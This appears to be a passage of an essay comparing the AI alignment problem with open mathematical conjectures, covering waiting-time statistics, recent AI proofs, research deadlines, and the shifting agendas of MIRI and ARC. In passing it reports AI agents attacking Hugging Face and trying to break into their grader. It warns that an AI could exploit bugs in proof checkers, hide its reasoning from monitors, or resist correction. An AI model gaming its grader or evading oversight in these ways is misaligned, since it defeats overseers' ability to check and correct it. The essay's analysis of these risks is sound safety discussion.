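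A method for eliciting latent knowledge would be easier to judge when researchers knew facts that the model's overseers didn't, because they could test the method on those facts. But a model that says what the researchers believe would still pass the test, as with the better labels in the vault example.

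## How long open problems take, and whether more effort shortens the wait

Two studies have measured how long well-known conjectures usually stay open. If alignment resembles an open mathematical problem, those times might give a first guess at how long it will take to solve, though nobody can predict when mathematicians will settle a particular conjecture.

### Waiting times

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were posed and settled. It updated the list in 2020.

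Many of the conjectures are still open, and leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short. AI Impacts included them by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each open conjecture up to its present age. Suppose that, of five conjectures, mathematicians settled one after 20 years and another after 60, one has been open for 40 years, and two have been open for more than 60. After 20 years, four fifths are still open. The 40-year-old conjecture drops out of the count at 40 years because nobody knows how much longer it will stay open. Of the three left at 60 years, two stay open, so the estimated share still open is 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53 per cent.

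AI Impacts found that the share still open halves about every 117 years. On this pattern, a conjecture's age makes no difference to the chance that somebody settles it in the next ten years, which is

1 − 2^(−10/117) ≈ 0.06, or 6 per cent.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) revisits a 2010 New Scientist forecast. The forecast used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50 per cent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. Readers objected that the sample left out unsolved problems and that the number of mathematicians has grown a great deal.

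Hisano and Sornette studied 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. They could not reject the simplest model, a constant solution rate of 0.01 a year, which makes the average wait 100 years. Under this model, the chance of a solution within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. This is the faster of the two estimates, because an average wait of 100 years means that half of all conjectures are settled within 69 years.

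However, they did not think their data allowed a meaningful conclusion. The number of new conjectures has tripled about every 55 years, so most conjectures on the list are too recent to show long waits. Three other kinds of curve fitted the data about as well as the constant rate.

Their best guess was still that P versus NP had a 41 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. This matches 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance of solving a problem posed in 1971 within 53 years. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so at the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only about 11 per cent.

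Both lists contain only conjectures that people remember. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make waits look too short. But conjectures also become famous for being hard, and Hisano and Sornette think their list leaves out many that took only a few years or decades to solve. That would make waits look too long, and nobody knows which error is larger.

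Even accurate figures would be a weak guide to how long alignment will take. The studies measure time from when somebody states a conjecture, so they leave out the time it takes to find a good statement, which may be most of the work in alignment. Hisano and Sornette also count a disproof as a solution, but a proof that nobody can align advanced AI would not give people a safe system. A constant rate of solution is also hard to believe if the amount of effort changes greatly.

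### Person-years

The 2026 essay on what Olah's five marks mean compares the projects by effort instead of time. Its author asked AI models, mainly Claude Opus, for rough estimates of the person-years (years of full-time work by one person) in each.

| Project | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it | from the rocket equation to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
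| P versus NP, so far | since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

The models' estimates for alignment differed so much that one of ChatGPT's ranges started at 12,000 while one of Claude's ended at 8,700. The author took the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates. The rows also differ in scope, since the steam figure covers only people who worked mainly on safety, while the Apollo figure covers everyone who worked on the rockets.

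Even so, P versus NP has apparently taken several hundred times less work than Apollo, so the author thinks the upper end of Olah's line measures the need for a new paradigm rather than the amount of work.

The figures don't establish this conclusion, though it may be right. Apollo is finished, while nobody knows how much work P versus NP will eventually take. The author guesses a total of 6,000 to 60,000 person-years and calls the guess very arbitrary. The author also notes that few people are able or willing to work on the problem. If so, the low figure may partly reflect a shortage of mathematicians, and more work might have helped if anyone could have supplied it, as AI systems have now begun to do.

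### What AI systems have solved

AI's first successes in mathematics were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a test of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and keeps improving the best ones. By May 2025 mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer for 23, matched it for 36, and did worse on the other eight. Terence Tao, who took part, said that such systems were good at searching long lists for "low-hanging fruit", and that many failures went unreported.

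The problems of Paul Erdős provide a better record because researchers have tried long lists of them and reported how many they solved. According to Quanta Magazine, a team led by DeepMind described in January 2026 trying Gemini on 700 problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. The team reported new solutions to four and found forgotten published solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported solving nine of 353, or about 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath on a fixed budget, and the reported total across all attempts is five.

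These totals include problems of very different importance. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Most mathematicians had believed it. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, people were using related techniques on other problems.

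The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that, as of August, AI had solved no problems in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's list of open problems. It also described the Millennium Prize problems, which include P versus NP, as out of reach. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours and notes the human research that preceded their work.

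In October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the output came to 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

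The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (2026) that the model had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems. If each group settled one problem, the share would be 9.3 per cent. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 a year, mathematicians would need almost ten years to settle that share of a list. The comparison is rough, because some groups contain only partial progress and the 4,000 problems may be easier than famous conjectures. But it shows why a constant rate based on past centuries is a poor forecast for a period when effort suddenly becomes easier to supply.

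Many of the October results have proofs in Lean, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned some of the others could contain errors. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that by 20 November people had retracted several AI results without Lean proofs, but nobody had needed to retract one with a Lean proof.

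More results followed in the next few weeks:

- On 26 October OpenAI released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can be. It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI is withholding this 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.
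- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).
- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP.
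- On 24 November OpenAI claimed to have found exactly how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, a question that dates from the 1960s.

### Whether computing power can buy insight

Mathematicians had tried for decades to show that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions, and they would make prime numbers behave very strangely. OpenAI's October release included a proof that there are none. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, then found a simpler proof by talking to Astra, and how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, reduced it to three pages using more elementary methods.

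The proof fits on three pages, so the problem evidently didn't require long calculation. Specialists had spent decades on it without finding the right idea. It needed insight, as people who compare alignment with such problems would expect. But an AI system found an idea that worked, which suggests that computing power can sometimes supply insight too.

This could happen if an insight is like a lucky guess. Suppose each serious attempt at a problem has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the right idea, and the attempts are independent. An even chance of success then takes about 693 attempts. A few specialists might need a lifetime to make that many, but a company could run them in a day. If the chance is one in a trillion, the company will probably fail too. The method also requires a quick way to recognise the successful attempt, which Lean provides for mathematics. Otherwise somebody has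 to read hundreds of failures.

Some of the autumn's proofs may be combinations of known ideas. Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis used many things "that people had toyed with". At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was new theory and how much existing techniques. It may take months or years to find out, because Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to over a quarter of a million pages and Alpöge decided not to release it.

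The evidence for new ideas is clearer in the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the manuscript almost impossible to read without AI help. She also said it invents "a completely new bizarre code", according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

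VP ≠ VNP shows that people can also be wrong about which new theory a problem needs, and may wait for one that proves unnecessary. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had started a long research programme to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry. Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The proof adapts a theory that Volker Strassen developed for comparing tables of numbers and divides the problem into two cases, one of which relies on diagonalisation, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

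The effect of more computing power is also hard to separate from the effect of better models. In August OpenAI's Noam Brown said more computing power might bring the Millennium Prize problems within reach. The Navier–Stokes work used a large group of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, but it also used a newer model than the one that had failed in August. OpenAI has not published a test that gives the same model ten or a hundred times as much computing power on the problems it could not solve. Such a test would show much more directly whether the remaining problems need more attempts or something else.

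### Why experts still disagree about P versus NP

Fortnow does not think the new results bring a proof of P ≠ NP much closer. He argues that circuits of additions and multiplications may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so a limit on these circuits may imply little about ordinary computers.

Fortnow's example is deciding whether a circuit ever gives an output other than zero. For an arithmetic circuit of the kind in Valiant's conjecture, trying random numbers is enough. A polynomial in one variable of degree 10 is zero for at most ten values unless it is zero everywhere, so a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 will miss those values at least 99 per cent of the time. For a circuit made of ANDs and ORs, the only input that gives a 1 could be hidden among an enormous number that give 0, and the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. He concludes that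 P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

Aaronson drew the opposite conclusion the next day, partly because of the result on multiplying tables of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. OpenAI had already claimed a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, and it claims in its November paper that no method can do better. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving any such limit above n² to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

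The public record may be incomplete. Basu and Sabin (2026) report speculation that companies are withholding results that could threaten encryption, though nobody has published evidence of such a result (*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). P versus NP was still open at the end of November.

### Handing parts of alignment to AI systems

If these systems can settle exact questions with little effort, alignment researchers could use them on the exact questions the field already has. One is whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could work with much less computation when the prover makes many subclaims at once. A system could look for a better strategy or try to prove that none exists. Another is how to predict the average output of deep neural networks more efficiently than by sampling. An answer to either would help even if nobody knew how to align an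 AI as a whole.

Some exact questions would probably remain unsolved. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture may be one, because disproving it would settle P versus NP, and ARC expects it to be unprovable from the usual axioms.

People would not have to trust the system that produced a proof, as long as they could trust the program that checked it. This matters more in alignment than in number theory, because people may be trying to establish that system's motives. Aaronson warns that Lean, one such program, has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. He sees no sign that this has happened. Running the proof through several independently written checkers would make such bugs harder to exploit.

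Finding the right question may still take people a long time. Riemann, Erdős and Valiant had stated their conjectures decades or more before an AI system settled them. Even with the Erdős problems, Bloom had to work out sensible versions of the ones that Erdős had stated unclearly. DeepMind's second team then attempted only the problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. According to The Decoder, Tao expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what research should aim for.

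There is some evidence that AI systems can help with this part too. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians were using AlphaEvolve to search for rearrangements of a set of objects that made a certain measure of complexity as large as possible. When they examined the program it had written, they found that the rearrangements it produced formed cubes in many dimensions, a structure that had gone unnoticed for 50 years (Quanta Magazine). The mathematicians were the ones who recognised what was interesting about these examples. In alignment, somebody would similarly have to recognise that a new definition captured what people mean by "trying" or "wanting".

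Fast proofs can also show that a problem was badly stated, as they did with some of the Erdős problems. Researchers could propose a definition of a safe agent in the morning, learn by the afternoon that a useless or dangerous agent satisfies it, and try again.

How much time AI systems could save depends on how researchers currently spend it. Suppose a theory of alignment needs five ideas, developed one after another, and researchers take six months to find each idea and 18 months to prove what follows from it. If AI systems made the proofs almost instant, the work would take about two and a half years instead of ten. Any further savings would have to come from finding the ideas faster.

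## Deadlines and changing problem statements

Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, and the delay harmed nobody. A theory of alignment, however, would come too late if somebody had already built an AI system that people could not control. Nobody knows when that might happen, and the date depends partly on how fast companies choose to develop AI.

### What a deadline does to research

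Suppose a theory of alignment needs ten more years of work, but somebody will build a dangerous system in eight. The theory would be ready in time if researchers found a way to finish two years sooner or developers agreed to wait two years. Slowing AI development can therefore substitute for solving alignment sooner. Mathematicians working on P versus NP have no similar reason to ask others to slow down.

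A deadline also affects when to try a second approach. Suppose the best approach has a 70 per cent chance of working, and it takes eight years to find out. Without a deadline, researchers could try it first and turn to the second if it failed. If they have only eight years, the second can help only if somebody starts on it now, even though they will probably never need it.

This is why Christiano wants ARC to work on a backup before existing methods fail. He believes people can do much of the thinking in advance because the systems that defeat those methods will probably resemble current ones. In 2016 he published a guess about what very powerful AI would look like, and he considers it a good description of AI in 2026. He expects even less to change before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

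A deadline also makes partial results more valuable. A method that keeps AI systems safe up to a certain level of ability might let people use those systems for alignment research, or warn them early enough to stop, whereas a proof that some weak kinds of circuit cannot solve NP problems doesn't give anyone more time to prove the rest. The danger is that a developer continues past the level where the method works. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a hypothetical company that fixes every fault in a nearly dangerous model, then builds a more capable one that gets past the same tests. A little more work would have fixed the new model, but the company has no chance to do it.

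### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI spent years trying to find a solution sooner, then began campaigning for a delay. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as writing that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The research was meant to find a practical basis for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

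In early 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why policy and communication had become its priorities. MIRI had previously put more hope in alignment research than in an international halt because a halt seemed so hard to achieve, even though the research had made little progress. It had since become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 made some of its staff think that dangerous AI might need few further advances, or none. The public and policymakers had also taken MIRI's warnings more seriously than it expected, helped by ChatGPT's release, which made people more willing to discuss the danger. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he knew of no plan with a better chance.

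MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the aim as a halt lasting "a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. One person discussing the announcement said that the field still had no new institutional home and that researchers were mostly applying for funding separately. By December, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research everywhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

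Someone can stop doing mathematics and still believe that alignment resembles an unsolved mathematical problem. The comparison is even a reason to stop, because if nobody can predict when the necessary idea will come, it is reckless to rely on having it by a particular date.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's at MIRI, disagreed, writing in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. A reader thought that alignment might be solved within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach. They noted that conceptual progress can look impossible until somebody drops a mistaken assumption. The physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, for example, had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up absolute rest. Even if the reader was right, there might be little time to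 spare, since MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence in an autumn 2023 poll.

A halt would also need a condition for ending it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that would last until AI development could proceed without risks such as extinction. Officials would have to recognise when that point had come, which Bourgon expected to be difficult. Soares suggested that people could use the time to enhance human intelligence rather than work on alignment, because it would be much easier to tell whether enhancement had worked. He and Yudkowsky think people at today's level of ability should leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence.

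### What people could do with extra time

Christiano doubts that a delay could last as long as MIRI wants. In 2026 he wrote that even a very good effort at delay would probably gain months or years, not decades. He thought a four-year delay was less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of severe danger. If he is right, a delay could give researchers time to finish a theory that was nearly complete, but not one that still needed several decades of work.

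In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models. By then, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

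He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very well, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

Whether he is right about 2023 depends on what kind of work alignment needs. An extra year then would have been as useful as one now if alignment needs a series of theoretical ideas, but if it needs experiments, a year is more useful once there are models that resemble the dangerous ones. Christiano is less hopeful about learning from such models. He would not count on failures showing people how to fix them, because a model that attacks Hugging Face for a reward and one that tries to take over a government might differ only in ability.

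*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed laws that would slow AI development and limit how far AI systems could take over the work of improving themselves. But Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed that companies could build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Amodei has to assume that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. MIRI rejects that assumption, and in May 2026 it still considered catastrophe the most likely result if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods.

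### Whether incremental methods remove the deadline

The deadline would be less severe if researchers could improve their methods as AI systems advance. ARC accepts that developers may be able to adapt before failures become catastrophic, but thinks having better methods ready in advance would reduce the risk.

A reader of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argued that a superintelligent system built by current methods would be a larger version of systems people had already trained many times. The reader accepted that a new catastrophic fault could appear at any step, but saw no reason to think disaster was likely at the next one if the last few had gone well. Another reader suggested that an imperfectly aligned model might want to become better aligned and help people find its faults.

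Someone replied that this would work only if the model already had the right goal. A model that wanted people to flourish could learn more about what flourishing involves, but a model with a slightly different goal, which the reply called "human schmourishing", would use the same abilities to pursue that goal better and would resist correction.

Even if incremental methods work, they replace one distant deadline with a series of closer ones. Suppose each new model has a fault that takes three months to find and fix. Researchers can keep up if companies release a model every six months. But if AI systems speed up their own development until a new model appears every month, researchers fall two months further behind with each release, unless AI also makes the repairs faster. Amodei wants to avoid this situation by slowing down.

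### How statements change in mathematics

Problems in mathematics can change while researchers work on them, and the alignment problem has changed several times. People who compare alignment with a conjecture may assume instead that the question stays the same.

In 1900 Poincaré claimed to have a test for recognising a three-dimensional sphere, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a ball's surface. Roughly, a finite space without edges passes if every closed loop in it is the boundary of some surface. In 1904 he found a space that passed but was not a sphere, because some of its loops could not shrink to a point.

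A simpler example shows how a loop can be a boundary without being able to shrink to a point. On the surface of a doughnut with two holes, a loop around the narrow part between the holes bounds each half of the surface. It cannot shrink to a point without leaving the surface, because there is a hole on each side.

Poincaré then asked whether a space must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. This became the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers from 2002 and 2003.

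The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied changes like this in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, the formula is

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, so the result is 4.

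Some of Lakatos's characters say that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron, a response he calls monster-barring. Others limit the formula to shapes that seem safe. He thought people learned more by looking for the step in the proof that the example breaks. The usual proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat. This fails for the hollow cube because its inner and outer surfaces are separate, so the theorem needs a condition that rules out separate surfaces.

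His distinction helps in judging changes to the alignment problem. Changing the problem statement is a retreat if researchers do it only to avoid a difficulty, but it is progress if the difficulty led them to notice an assumption they had missed, even when the new statement covers less.

### MIRI's problem since 2001

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first full version of *Creating Friendly AI* to June 2001. MIRI says it turned to the problem of making AI friendly around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that the original assumption was completely wrong. This was progress, because the founders had missed the problem altogether.

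In 2013 MIRI began to focus on mathematical research, including the question of whether an agent could trust its successor. This question was much more precise than how to make AI friendly, but it left out what the agent's goals should be. The Löbian obstacle was one reason to study agents that reason with probabilities, and the 2014 agenda listed logical uncertainty as a separate problem. Lakatos would probably have approved of this change, because the failed attempt had shown that requiring proof caused the trouble.

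In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant grouped these problems under the name "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Soares and Fallenstein had already described the basic difficulty in 2014. Standard theories of prediction place the predictor outside the world, so any program can serve as a guess about how that world works. A real agent should consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody could say exactly which worlds contain a given program, or how to decide which of them are simplest. Such an agent also faces logical uncertainty, because what happens in its world depends partly on calculations it hasn't finished.

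The new name, "embedded agency", helped explain why the earlier problems belonged together. But the problem statement had become broader and less precise, and no single theorem would settle it.

None of these changes was a response to modern language models, which came later, but those models do affect another part of the 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein thought people could not plausibly write out their intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. Language models have made this part of the problem easier because they learn a lot about those intentions from ordinary text. Developers still have to make a system act on what it understands, and Soares and Fallenstein also warned that understanding a goal does not mean adopting it. For example, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they still use contraception.

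### ARC's problem since 2021

ARC began in 2021 with eliciting latent knowledge, a problem it had not stated exactly. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu turned to heuristic arguments. This work developed into formal explanations of neural networks, which ARC regards as the most promising approach to its original research agenda.

The matching sampling principle followed in 2025. It gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a much clearer measure of success, since an estimator either matches sampling or doesn't. ARC's Michael Winer credits this change with producing many concrete technical problems, and progress on them has made ARC's overall plan clearer.

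But ARC also gave up part of its original goal. In its work on eliciting latent knowledge, it looked for a method that would work in every plausible scenario. The average-case version of the new principle requires accuracy only on average over random networks, and trained networks are far from random. Winer hopes that information about a trained network's structure can close this gap by identifying a narrower group in which the network is typical. For example, a random string of 1,000 bits is extremely unlikely to have every odd-numbered bit equal to the next one, but such a string is typical of those made by choosing 500 random bits and writing each one twice.

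If this works for trained networks, the average-case principle will have been a useful intermediate step. Otherwise, adopting it will look more like what Lakatos's characters do when they limit Euler's formula to safe examples. ARC has also put off the proposal meant to connect its explanations to deception, which means ARC could solve the new problem without solving the old one.

Language models seem to have had little influence on these changes, since much of ARC's recent work concerns random networks and circuits. But Christiano now thinks that his 2016 post paid too much attention to inventing new methods, and that most alignment work should aim at scientific understanding.

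### What remains different

An exactly stated mathematical question keeps the same answer even if mathematicians later change the question. Poincaré's 1900 test for the three-dimensional sphere still fails, and Euler's formula still holds for solid cubes. Theorems about alignment last in the same way, so logical inductors will still have the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved even if companies build a different kind of AI.

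Whether a method will keep advanced AI systems safe can change when the systems do. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal a harmful plan today, but it will stop working if later models do the same reasoning without writing it down. Soares and Fallenstein tried to avoid this difficulty by choosing problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. The matching sampling principle similarly covers every network design, but researchers still have to build an estimator for each one, including the transformer, which current language models use.

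A solution to alignment protects people only if developers use it, whereas Perelman's theorem would be true even if everyone ignored it. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of adopting a safe training method. The chance that all five adopt it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Christiano insists on competitive methods to raise this chance.

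*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a company that knows how to align a superintelligent system but skips the work, either because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power. Its author would put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10 per cent even if alignment were easy and methods tested on weaker systems also worked on superintelligent ones.

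Amodei hopes that competition can spread good practice as well as bad. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He does not think persuasion is enough, which is one reason he wants laws.

Slowing down depends on adoption too. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, a step the company could take alone. Industry-wide limits on the pace of development would need other companies to agree and, for some measures, help from governments. Worldwide limits would also need authoritarian states to cooperate and a way to check that they complied.
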